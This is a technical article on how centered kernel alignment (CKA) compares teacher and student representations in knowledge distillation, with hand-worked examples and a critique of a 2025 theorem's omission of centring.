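# When centered kernel alignment (CKA) misses differences in geometry between a teacher model and its distilled student

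## Representations, distillation and how CKA compares two models

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the internal representations of two neural networks are. It compares the activations that the networks produce on the same inputs, and it works even when one network is wider than the other. That makes it popular in knowledge distillation, where engineers train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). Some use CKA during training to make the student's representations more like the teacher's, and others compute it afterwards as evidence that the student kept the teacher's representations. A score near 1 doesn't always mean that the two models arrange their inputs in nearly the same way, though people usually read it that way.

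### Representations, features and principal components

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, the layer's activations. The activations for a fixed set of inputs form a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this matrix the model's representation at that layer. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, each input is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, so the representation of 5,000 inputs is a cloud of 5,000 points.

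A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, and much research on language models treats features as directions in this space. In *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) list gender, truthfulness and refusal among the properties for which researchers have found such directions. A matrix can therefore also have one row per feature, each a vector of length 1 in that feature's direction, as in their theory. CKA accepts either kind of row.

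In superposition, a model stores more features than its representation space has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. A high-dimensional space can fit many more of these directions than it has dimensions. For example, Bhattarai and colleagues generated 22,026 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, with no inner product between any two larger than 0.2 in absolute value.

Principal components describe the shape of the whole cloud. After we subtract the mean row from every row to center the cloud at the origin, the first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The list of these variances, largest first, is the representation's spectrum. A feature can lie along a direction of large or small variance, and its place in the spectrum need not match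 its importance for any given task.

### Distillation and its dimension problem

Bhattarai and colleagues describe the standard recipe, which trains the student with two penalties, one for answers that differ from the correct labels and one for output probabilities that differ from the teacher's. Comparing outputs is easy because both models choose among the same classes or words.

A student can match its teacher's outputs without matching its internal features. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that a model's output is its last layer of features multiplied by a matrix of weights, and two such products can be equal even when the features differ. If both weight matrices are orthogonal (they only rotate or reflect), the features must match too, up to scale. Without such a condition, whether the features match is an open question, which the paper checks empirically with CKA.

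Feature distillation tries to close the gap by adding a penalty on the hidden layers, where the two models no longer have a common format. In one of Bhattarai and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's rows have length 1,000 and the student's have length 500, so one can't be subtracted from the other. A common remedy is to train a linear map that converts the student's rows to the teacher's length. Bhattarai and colleagues object that such a map may be too powerful. It can bring the student's space into agreement with the teacher's, so a small remaining error is weak evidence about the student's own geometry.

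The other remedy is to compare the relations between rows instead of the rows themselves. The Gram matrix of a representation is the table of inner products between all pairs of its rows. Entry (3, 7) is large and positive if inputs 3 and 7 lie in similar directions from the origin, zero if their directions are perpendicular, and negative if they point away from each other. For 5,000 inputs, the table is 5,000 by 5,000, whether the layer has 1,000 neurons or 500. The teacher's and student's tables are therefore the same size, and every entry in one has a counterpart in the other.

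CKA compares these tables without a trained map. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this as an advantage, since its CKA loss beat three older feature losses without adding parameters to the training. *Deep Reprogramming Distillation for Medical Foundation Models* (2026) used a CKA loss between teacher and student features, intended to make training less sensitive to random seeds and differences in model structure.

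### Linear CKA, step by step

Let $X$ be the teacher's representation and $Y$ the student's, with the same inputs in the same order.

The first step is centring, which subtracts the mean row of $X$ from every row of $X$ and does the same for $Y$, so that the position of each cloud makes no difference. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, show why this matters. In their example, some points sit at (−1, 0) with the label −1 and the others sit at (1, 0) with the label +1, so position predicts the label perfectly. They then add 1 to every inner product, which is equivalent to giving every point an extra coordinate with the same value and so adds no information. Without centring, the alignment between the points and their labels drops as low as 0.71, depending on how many points sit on each side. With centring, it is 1 for every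 such mixture. On Splice, a real dataset, the correlation between alignment and the accuracy of various classifiers was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without it.

Next, form the two Gram matrices, $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$. (The superscript turns rows into columns.)

Finally, treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

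The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in $K$ and $L$. The vertical bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 exactly when $K$ is a positive multiple of $L$. Rotating either cloud or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score.

There is a second way to write the same quantity, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give for centred $X$ and $Y$:

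$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|}$$

The two agree because $\langle XX^{\mathsf T},YY^{\mathsf T}\rangle$ is the trace of $XX^{\mathsf T}YY^{\mathsf T}$, and moving the last $Y^{\mathsf T}$ to the front gives the trace of $Y^{\mathsf T}XX^{\mathsf T}Y$, which is the sum of the squared entries of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$. The numerator is therefore never negative, and neither is the score. Each entry of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ is, up to a constant factor, the covariance between one student neuron and one teacher neuron, so comparing how the models relate inputs to each other also compares their neurons. Computing the numerator from $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ often takes less memory, too. For 50,000 inputs, a Gram matrix has 2.5 billion entries, while $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ for widths of 1,000 and 500 has only 500,000.

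CKA measures the similarity between two inputs with a function called a kernel. Linear CKA uses the inner product of their representations, but other kernels are possible, such as one that decreases with distance. Kornblith and colleagues found little difference between these two kernels in most of their experiments, and nearly everyone in distillation uses the linear one.

Some researchers, including Bhattarai and colleagues, write the CKA formula without the centring step and state separately that the features are already centred. That formula gives a different score if the features are not centred. The uncorrected CKA estimate is also biased when there are fewer inputs than dimensions, so Klabunde and colleagues point to a corrected estimator for that case.

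### Where CKA came from

Statisticians had the formula for linear CKA decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, called it the RV coefficient and used it to compare two configurations of the same n points, one in p dimensions and one in q, as when comparing a teacher and a student. Machine learning researchers developed it separately. In 2001 Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed the cosine between two uncentred Gram matrices as a test of whether a kernel suits a learning task. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a test statistic for whether two sets of variables are independent. With the linear kernel, HSIC is the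 numerator of CKA up to a constant. Cortes and colleagues combined centring and normalisation in 2012. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, review this family of coefficients and note that separate research communities often rediscovered one another's work.

An experiment by Kornblith and colleagues made CKA popular. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each with different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. A sensible measure should identify the layer at the same depth, and linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time.

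The main alternatives to CKA were variants of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which searches for combinations of one network's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of the other's. They identified the right layer between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression from one layer to the other and 22.2% for linear HSIC, which is CKA without the normalisation. CKA weights directions by their variance, while CCA counts a shared direction of tiny variance as much as one of large variance. In these networks the agreement was mostly in the high-variance directions. The layer before the output had 64 neurons, but two separately trained copies shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions there, roughly one for each of the ten image classes.

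The result was less one-sided for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In the same paper, every measure passed the matching test on Transformer encoders trained to translate English to German. Kornblith and colleagues took the activations at four points within each layer, and a CCA measure beat linear CKA at three of them. After the residual connection, for instance, the CCA measure found the right layer 95.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for linear CKA.

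To pass this test, a measure only has to score the correct layer higher than the other candidates. The test therefore doesn't show what a score of 0.9 or 0.97 means when there is only one pair to compare, such as a teacher and its student.

### Four points, worked by hand

For example, suppose a teacher represents four inputs in two dimensions, at the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each coordinate encodes a binary feature. The first might separate English texts from French ones, and the second might separate formal texts from casual ones. The student keeps only the first coordinate, so it represents the same inputs as 1, 1, −1 and −1.

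Both means are zero already, so centring changes nothing. The Gram matrices are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying matching entries of $K$ and $L$ gives 4 in each row and 16 in total. The squares in $K$ add up to 32 and those in $L$ to 16, so the norms are 5.66 and 4. CKA is 16 / (5.66 × 4), or 0.71. The student has lost half of what the teacher encoded, and CKA reflects this loss with a score well below 1.

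If the teacher's second coordinate shrinks from ±1 to ±0.5 and the student stays the same, the first row of $K$ becomes 1.25, 0.75, −0.75, −1.25, and the other rows contain the same four numbers in a different order. The sum of products is still 16, but the squared entries of $K$ now add up to 17. Its norm therefore falls to 4.12, and CKA rises to 16 / (4.12 × 4), which is 0.97.

The student still maps the formal and the casual English text to the same point, so no classifier that uses the student's representation could tell them apart. In the teacher, only the size of the second coordinate has changed, and its sign still separates formal from casual without error. If that coordinate is ±s, the CKA score is $1/\sqrt{1+s^4}$, which is 0.99995 at s = 0.1.

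A different one-dimensional student, which keeps the second coordinate and drops the first, scores 0.24 against the teacher with the shrunken coordinate. Like the first student, it keeps one of the two binary features. The rest of the text explains why the first student nevertheless scores 0.97.

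## What it means for two representations to have the same geometry

Two separately trained networks almost never produce the same activation matrix, if only because the order of a layer's neurons is arbitrary. Whether a student has the same geometry as its teacher therefore depends on which differences we choose to ignore. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) make that choice explicit by picking a set of allowed transformations, such as all rotations. They count two representations as equivalent if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. Otherwise, the distance between the two is the difference that remains after applying the transformation that brings them closest together. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, a measure can't distinguish representations that differ only by a transformation it allows, so enlarging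 the set means ignoring more differences.

Four notions of sameness matter for distillation, from strictest to loosest: equal Gram matrices, equality up to shift and uniform scale, equality up to any invertible linear map, and having the same properties readable by a linear probe. We can tell them apart by comparing five students with the teacher from the earlier example, whose shrunken second coordinate makes the four texts form a wide rectangle.

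| | English, formal | English, casual | French, formal | French, casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) |
| Turned student | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) |
| Enlarged student | (5, 1) | (5, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Stretched student | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Tapered student | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 1.5) | (−1, −1.5) |
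| Flattened student | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The turned student is the teacher rotated by a quarter turn. The enlarged student is twice the teacher's size and shifted three units to the right. The stretched student is four times as tall as the teacher but no wider. In the tapered student, the English texts are in the same positions as in the teacher, but the French texts are three times as far apart. The flattened student is the one-dimensional student described earlier, which represents language but not formality.

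### Equal Gram matrices

Under the strictest notion, every inner product between two rows must be the same in both models. The Gram matrix distance measures how far a student is from that:

$$D(X,Y)=\|K-L\|=\|XX^{\mathsf T}-YY^{\mathsf T}\|$$

Bhattarai and colleagues define perfect geometric alignment as a distance of zero, and the turned student meets this standard. The inner product of the two English texts is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75 in the teacher and (−0.5) × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.75 in the turned student.

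Rotations and reflections are the only freedom that this notion leaves. As Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) explain in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, two representations with the same Gram matrix always differ by an orthogonal transformation, one that rotates or reflects the whole space. (If one representation is narrower, we first give it extra columns of zeros.) So there is another way to run the same test: rotate the student onto the teacher as well as possible and measure what is left over. That remainder is the Procrustes distance, which uses centred $X$ and $Y$:

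$$P(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|$$

The minimum runs over all orthogonal matrices $Q$, but finding it doesn't take a search. Squaring the norm gives $\|X\|^2+\|Y\|^2$ minus twice the overlap between $X$ and $YQ$. The largest overlap that any rotation can achieve is the sum of the singular values of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes. This sum is the matrix's nuclear norm, which we write with a star:

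$$P^2=\mathrm{tr}\,K+\mathrm{tr}\,L-2\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_*$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}\,K$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the teacher's rows, and $\mathrm{tr}\,L$ is the same for the student.

Theorem 3 in Bhattarai and colleagues' paper states that the Procrustes distance is zero exactly when the Gram matrix distance is zero. If $X=YQ$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, then $XX^{\mathsf T}=YQQ^{\mathsf T}Y^{\mathsf T}=YY^{\mathsf T}$, because $QQ^{\mathsf T}$ is the identity matrix. Conversely, if the Gram matrices are equal, $X$ and $Y$ can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

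A student with fewer dimensions than its teacher may be unable to match the teacher's Gram matrix exactly. Equal Gram matrices have equal rank, so a 500-dimensional student can match a 1,000-dimensional teacher only if the teacher's rows span at most 500 dimensions. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume something close to this condition.

### Equal up to shift and uniform scale

The enlarged student has the same shape as the teacher in the everyday sense, as a photograph and its enlargement do, but the distance between their Gram matrices is 51. Centring both representations reduces the distance to 12.4, and also halving the student's coordinates reduces it to zero.

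CKA builds both corrections in, so it gives the enlarged student a score of 1. The Procrustes distance removes the shift but not the scale, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes in comparing it with a scale-free version that measures an angle. The cosine of that angle is the normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which runs from 0 to 1 like CKA:

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_*}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,K\;\mathrm{tr}\,L}}$$

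Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) takes its name from the Bures distance, which physicists use to tell quantum states apart. The Bures distance compares two Gram matrices without rotating anything. Harvey and colleagues proved that it equals the Procrustes distance for centred representations, and that NBS is the cosine of the angle that remains after the best rotation. If we centre both representations and scale each to a norm of 1, the Procrustes distance $P$ satisfies $P^2=2-2\,\mathrm{NBS}$.

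The numerators of NBS and CKA are both computed from the singular values of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$. NBS adds them up, while CKA adds up their squares, which gives the largest ones more weight. Neither score changes when a representation is shifted, uniformly scaled, rotated or reflected. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) lists the same invariances for CKA and the Procrustes shape distance.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should disregard rotation. Renumbering a layer's neurons is a special case of rotation, and the score shouldn't depend on how they are numbered. Rotation also preserves every distance and inner product. If the distribution of random starting weights is the same in every direction, a network that receives rotated activations has the same distribution of training runs as one that receives the originals. Rotation can matter when individual axes have meaning,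 however. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings in which an axis is a scale from "bright" to "dark", and after a rotation that axis would no longer have this meaning.

Kornblith and colleagues expect a similarity measure to be unaffected by uniform scaling, though they give no separate argument for this. They do explain why it's hard to also allow a different scale for each axis. Every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection. A measure unaffected by any of these steps is therefore unaffected by every invertible linear map.

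### Equal up to any invertible linear map

The stretched student differs from the teacher by such a map, which multiplies the second coordinate by 4. In the teacher, texts in different languages are further apart than texts of different formality, but in the stretched student this order is reversed. No rotation can fix this, because each text in the student has to match the same text in the teacher. Turning the tall rectangle on its side would make its outline similar to the teacher's but put every text in the wrong corner.

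CCA gives the stretched student a perfect score, since it disregards the variance along each direction. So does the projection loss, the error that remains after the best linear map $P$ from the student's space to the teacher's:

$$D_{\mathrm{proj}}(X,Y)=\min_{P}\|YP-X\|$$

Dividing the stretched student's second coordinate by 4 reproduces the teacher exactly, so the loss is 0. The distance between the original student's Gram matrix and the teacher's is 15.

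Theorem 2 of Bhattarai and colleagues gives the conditions under which zero loss makes the two Gram matrices equal. If the loss is zero, then $X=YP$, so the teacher's Gram matrix is $YPP^{\mathsf T}Y^{\mathsf T}$. This equals the student's Gram matrix, $YY^{\mathsf T}$, if $PP^{\mathsf T}$ is the identity, which means that $P$ maps the student's space into the teacher's while preserving lengths and angles. This condition is also necessary if the student's rows span its whole space. If they lie in a smaller subspace, $P$ only has to preserve lengths and angles within that subspace, but Bhattarai and colleagues consider this exception largely unrealistic. Ordinary distillation doesn't require $P$ to preserve lengths and angles, which supports their objection that a trained map is too powerful.

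One can reasonably argue that the stretched student should still count as equivalent to the teacher. If a layer's activations $X$ go into a next layer with weights $W$, replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$, for an invertible matrix $A$, leaves the output unchanged, so the stretching seems to make no difference to what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues grant this point, but they raise several objections to building the invariance into a similarity measure.

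Ignoring invertible linear maps causes a problem in wide layers. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and two representations $X$ and $Y$ both have the highest possible rank. Then any measure that ignores invertible linear maps must give $X$ and $Y$ the same score against every third representation. When the numbers of neurons and inputs are equal, this follows because $X$ is a square matrix with an inverse, so $A=X^{-1}Y$ is an invertible map with $XA=Y$. The measure gives $X$ and $XA$ the same score, so it gives $X$ and $Y$ the same score. A wide enough layer of random noise would therefore get the same score against the teacher as the teacher gets against itself.

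After centring, one dimension fewer than the number of texts is enough. Four texts in three dimensions form a tetrahedron (unless they lie in a plane), and a linear map can turn any tetrahedron centred at the origin into any other. The condition is easy to meet in distillation, where losses often use small batches. In Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 and 500 dimensions, each batch held 256 vectors. On a single batch, a measure invariant to such maps would give every full-rank student the same score.

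The other objections concern training. In linear networks, gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, and if training stops early, the result depends on the scale of the inputs. So a stretched representation isn't equivalent to the original for learning. The scale along each direction also carries information, since separately trained networks agree mostly in the high-variance directions. A measure that ignores scale would give two networks the same score whether they agree only in their largest components or only in their smallest.

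These are good reasons to prefer CKA for studying how networks learn. They are weaker when the student's training is finished and we want to know what its later layers can do with the representation, because those layers can undo the stretching. CKA's emphasis on large components is also why the flattened student scores 0.97.

A recent result suggests that the choice between strict and loose notions may sometimes matter less. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks that match up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers. They prove that if the task makes essential use of every neuron in the earlier layer, the neurons in that layer must also match one to one. Intuitively, the nonlinear step between the layers acts on each neuron separately, so a mismatch between neurons would cause a difference in the next layer that no linear map can remove.

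That still doesn't guarantee equal geometry, because in networks with ReLU units, which set negative activations to zero, the theorem allows for a different scale on each matched neuron. The teacher and the stretched student would count as strongly aligned by this standard, although their CKA is 0.47. The exact theorem also assumes a perfect linear match. Other versions cover approximate matches, but not a student too small to match its teacher even roughly.

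### The same properties readable by a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a representation to test whether it encodes some property. In the tapered student, as in the teacher, a linear probe can use the first coordinate to separate English from French and the second to separate formal from casual, both without error. But no linear map turns the teacher's points into the tapered student's. The teacher's points form a rectangle, which a linear map can only turn into a parallelogram, and the tapered student's points form a trapezoid.

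*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses an even looser definition, in which two representations are similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. By that definition, every student that puts the four texts at four different points is equivalent to the teacher, even if no straight line separates its formal texts from its casual ones. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a similarity measure for a related reason. In a network whose layers are all invertible, every layer contains all the information in the input, so all layers would count as equally similar.

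CKA can be derived from linear probes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start with a target $z$, which assigns a number to each input. They then choose weights $w$ that make the teacher's readout $Xw$ agree with the target as much as possible, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The best readout is proportional to $Kz$, the teacher's Gram matrix times the target. For the student, it is proportional to $Lz$. Averaging the inner product of these two readouts over random targets with uncorrelated entries, then normalising, gives exactly CKA. Penalising the size of the readout instead of the weights gives CCA.

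This explains the flattened student's score. For the target "language", which is +1 for English and −1 for French, the teacher's readout is $Kz=4z$. For "formality" it is only $Kz=z$, because formality has the smaller coordinate and would need larger weights to give as strong a signal. The flattened student's readout is $4z$ for language and zero for formality. The average therefore combines a strong signal on which the models agree with a weak one that the student lacks. Language contributes 16 to the squared norm of the teacher's Gram matrix and formality contributes 1, so losing formality reduces CKA only to $\sqrt{16/17}$, or 0.97.

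An ordinary probe tests one chosen property, and if its weight penalty is mild, it can use large weights to read a small coordinate. CKA instead averages over all possible targets, most of which are of no interest, and gives each a weight that depends on variance.

### How the students score

The table below shows all the measures after centring. The CCA column is the mean squared canonical correlation.

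| Student | Gram matrix distance | Procrustes distance | CKA | NBS | CCA | Projection loss | Properties a linear probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | language, formality |
| Enlarged | 12.4 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | language, formality |
| Stretched | 15 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | language, formality |
| Tapered | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.45 | language, formality |
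| Flattened | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | language |

The flattened student is the only one that has lost a property, yet its CKA score is well above those of the stretched and tapered students. Replacing CKA with a supposedly stricter measure doesn't fix this. The flattened student is closer to the teacher than all but the turned student by Gram matrix distance and Procrustes distance, and it ties with the tapered student by NBS. Its CCA score is perfect because the narrower model has only one dimension to compare. Among the numerical measures, only the projection loss ranks it last, since no linear map can recover the missing coordinate.

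### Two meanings of "orthogonal perturbation"

An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the whole space, as with the turned student. It keeps all distances between points the same, and CKA stays at 1 by design.

Perpendicular displacement means moving points along directions that the representation did not use before. For example, we could give the teacher a third coordinate that is +0.5 for the formal English and casual French texts and −0.5 for the other two. The distance between the two English texts rises from 1 to 1.41. A linear probe can now separate formal English and casual French from the other two texts, which no straight line could do in the flat rectangle. The geometry has changed, but the CKA between the old and new versions is 0.97.

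Bhattarai and colleagues use displacements of this kind to illustrate their argument against CKA. They start with vectors that point in two opposite directions and move some of them along new perpendicular directions. CKA's invariance to orthogonal transformations is therefore irrelevant to their example. The points have to move by different amounts, however, because centring removes a shift that moves them all by the same amount in the same direction.

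### Perfect and imperfect matches

CKA is 1, a perfect match, exactly when the Procrustes distance is 0, provided that we centre both representations and scale each to a norm of 1 before computing the distance. A CKA of 1 means that one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other. After the rescaling, both Gram matrices have a trace of 1, so they must be equal, and the Procrustes distance is 0. Conversely, a Procrustes distance of 0 means that the rescaled Gram matrices are equal, so CKA is 1.

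The abstract of Bhattarai and colleagues' paper states that projection losses and CKA "cannot capture the feature structure, even under zero loss". This is true of projection losses, as the stretched student shows, but false for CKA. In their theory all rows have length 1, so both Gram matrices have ones along the diagonal, and if one is a multiple of the other, they must be identical. Their Theorem 1 is about scores close to 1 rather than exactly 1.

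The Gram matrix distance looks much stricter than CKA, but for centred representations we can split it into two parts:

$$\|K-L\|^2=\big(\|K\|-\|L\|\big)^2+2\,\|K\|\,\|L\|\,\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}\big)$$

The first part depends only on the size of the two matrices, and the second contains CKA. For the stretched student, the squared distance is 225, of which 153 comes from size and 72 from the mismatch that CKA measures. If we divide each matrix by its norm, the first part disappears and the squared distance becomes 2 − 2·CKA, an identity that Harvey and colleagues give in their 2023 paper. The Gram matrix distance is therefore stricter than CKA only because it also counts differences in offset and scale.

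NBS is different, because no formula converts a CKA score into an NBS score. In simulations with random matrices, Harvey and colleagues found that the two could differ by a factor of two or three. They also derived limits, which depend on the ranks of the two representations, $r_X$ and $r_Y$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}}\;\le\;\mathrm{NBS}^2\;\le\;\min(r_X,r_Y)\,\mathrm{CKA}$$

For two-dimensional representations, the square of NBS must be between half of CKA and twice CKA. With ranks of 1,000 and 500, however, the lower limit is CKA divided by 707, so these limits alone barely constrain the NBS of a real student with a high CKA.

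In the 2024 paper, Harvey and colleagues show that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the two models' linear readouts. The reverse is guaranteed only if the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions. When it is spread over many, the readouts can be close on average even though the Procrustes distance is large. The Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter measure, although the flattened student shows that a stricter measure of geometry doesn't always ensure that a particular property is preserved.

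For imperfect matches, 1 − CKA and 1 − NBS also don't behave like distances, because they can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Williams and colleagues stress this rule, and in a sample of 100,000 pairs of image networks, they found violations for 10,128 pairs with a measure equivalent to 1 − NBS. Converting either score to an angle gives a distance that obeys the rule.

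Differences in geometry can add up when engineers distil in stages. Suppose a medium-sized model has a CKA of 0.97 with the teacher, and a small student has a CKA of 0.97 with the medium-sized model. Each score corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees, so the teacher and the small student can be about 28 degrees apart, which is a CKA of 0.88.

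## The 2025 theorem that CKA misses a change of geometry

Bhattarai and colleagues support their case against CKA with Theorem 1, which states that we can move a teacher's Gram matrix away from the student's while CKA hardly drops. With a small correction, the theorem holds for CKA as most researchers define it. But the proof only shifts and shrinks the teacher's whole cloud of points, and CKA is designed to ignore both changes.

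### The construction

The theorem starts from a perfect match, in which teacher and student have the same Gram matrix $K$. Both clouds are centred, every row has length 1, and the teacher has more dimensions than the student. (Real activations rarely meet the first two conditions together, because scaling each row to length 1 usually moves the mean.) For any number ε from 0 to 1, the theorem promises a new teacher with a Gram matrix $\tilde K$ such that

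$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\tilde K-K\|=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\|K-J\|$$

where $J$ is a table of the same size as $K$ with a 1 in every cell. Bhattarai and colleagues use 1 − CKA as their CKA distance. They build the new teacher by mixing the two tables:

$$\tilde K=(1-\varepsilon)K+\varepsilon J$$

A symmetric matrix $M$ is the Gram matrix of some set of points exactly when it is positive semidefinite, meaning that $z^{\mathsf T}Mz$ is never negative for any list of numbers $z$. Both $K$ and $J$ are positive semidefinite, so any mixture of them with non-negative weights is also a Gram matrix. The diagonal entries of $\tilde K$ are (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 1 = 1, so the new rows also have length 1.

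The proof requires a wider teacher only so that these rows fit. Since $K$ is also the student's Gram matrix, its rank is at most the student's number of dimensions. Adding $J$ raises the rank by one, so the new teacher may need one more dimension than the student.

The proof stops at the Gram matrix, but we can also write the new points down. If $x$ is a row of the old teacher, the new row is

$$\tilde x=\big(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\;x,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

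The inner product of two such rows is (1 − ε) times their old inner product, plus ε, as required. The change scales every point towards the origin by the same factor and then gives each point the same new coordinate.

For example, when ε is 0.36, the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) become (0.8, 0, 0.6), (−0.8, 0, 0.6), (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, −0.8, 0.6). On a globe, they would have moved from the equator to about 37 degrees north. They still form a square, with sides 0.8 times as long as before.

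### Why CKA stays at exactly 1

In the example, the mean row is (0, 0, 0.6), and centring leaves the original square at 0.8 times its size. In general, centring turns $J$ into a table of zeros and leaves $K$ alone, because $K$ comes from centred points. So the centred version of $\tilde K$ is $(1-\varepsilon)K$, a positive multiple of $K$, and CKA is 1 for every ε below 1. (At ε = 1 all the points coincide and CKA is undefined.)

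The Procrustes distance between the centred and rescaled clouds also misses the change, because it is always 0 when CKA is 1. Replacing the inner product in CKA with a kernel that decreases with distance does not help either. Kornblith and colleagues set the width of their kernel to a fraction of the median distance between points. Here all distances and their median shrink by the same factor, so the kernel gives the same table as before.

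*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) proves the same invariance for any measure that centres two similarity tables and ignores the scale of each. Centring a table, rescaling it and adding a suitable constant table leaves the score unchanged. Khandait and Gerken chose this operation because it turns a similarity table into the transition probabilities of a random walk, with every row adding up to 1. For centred rows of length 1, the operation gives $(K+J)/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows. This is Bhattarai and colleagues' new teacher at ε = ½, apart from an overall factor. In the four-point example, a walker at the first point stays there with probability ½, never jumps to the opposite point, and moves to each of the other two with probability ¼. Khandait and Gerken rely on the new table containing the same geometry as the old one, while Bhattarai and colleagues treat the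 difference between the two tables as a loss of geometry.

### The missing centring step

The disagreement arises because Bhattarai and colleagues leave the centring step out of the formula. This doesn't affect the result for the original teacher and the student, but the new teacher's mean row has length √ε, so the uncentred formula no longer gives CKA.

Cortes and colleagues proved a small lemma that shows where the two formulas part ways. The inner product of two centred tables stays the same if we centre only one of them. The student's table is already centred, so the numerator of CKA is $(1-\varepsilon)\|K\|^2$ with or without the centring step. Only the norm of the new teacher's table differs. Without centring, the score is

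$$A=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\|K\|}{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\|K\|^2+\varepsilon^2n^2}}$$

The term $\varepsilon^2n^2$ is the squared norm of $\varepsilon J$. The cross term is zero because the rows of $K$ sum to zero.

This uncentred score can fall far below 1 − ε, which contradicts the theorem's bound. One counterexample uses 200 feature vectors, which are the unit vectors along 100 perpendicular axes and their opposites. Each row of $K$ contains a 1, a −1 and 198 zeros, so the norm of $K$ is √400 = 20. With ε = 0.1, the score is 18 / √(324 + 400) = 0.67. The distance is therefore 0.33, more than three times the theorem's maximum of 0.1.

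The table below shows the same 200 vectors for three values of ε, with the distances computed between the old and new teachers.

| ε, the claimed maximum for 1 − CKA | 1 − CKA, without centring | 1 − CKA, with centring | 1 − NBS, without centring | Gram matrix distance, without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.05 | 20.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.29 | 100.5 |

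For the two larger values of ε, uncentred CKA is much more sensitive than uncentred NBS, but the reverse is true when ε is very small. At ε = 0.001, for instance, 1 − CKA is about a tenth of 1 − NBS. This construction is therefore a poor argument for preferring Procrustes to CKA, because neither measure detects the change with centring and rescaling, and CKA is often more sensitive without them.

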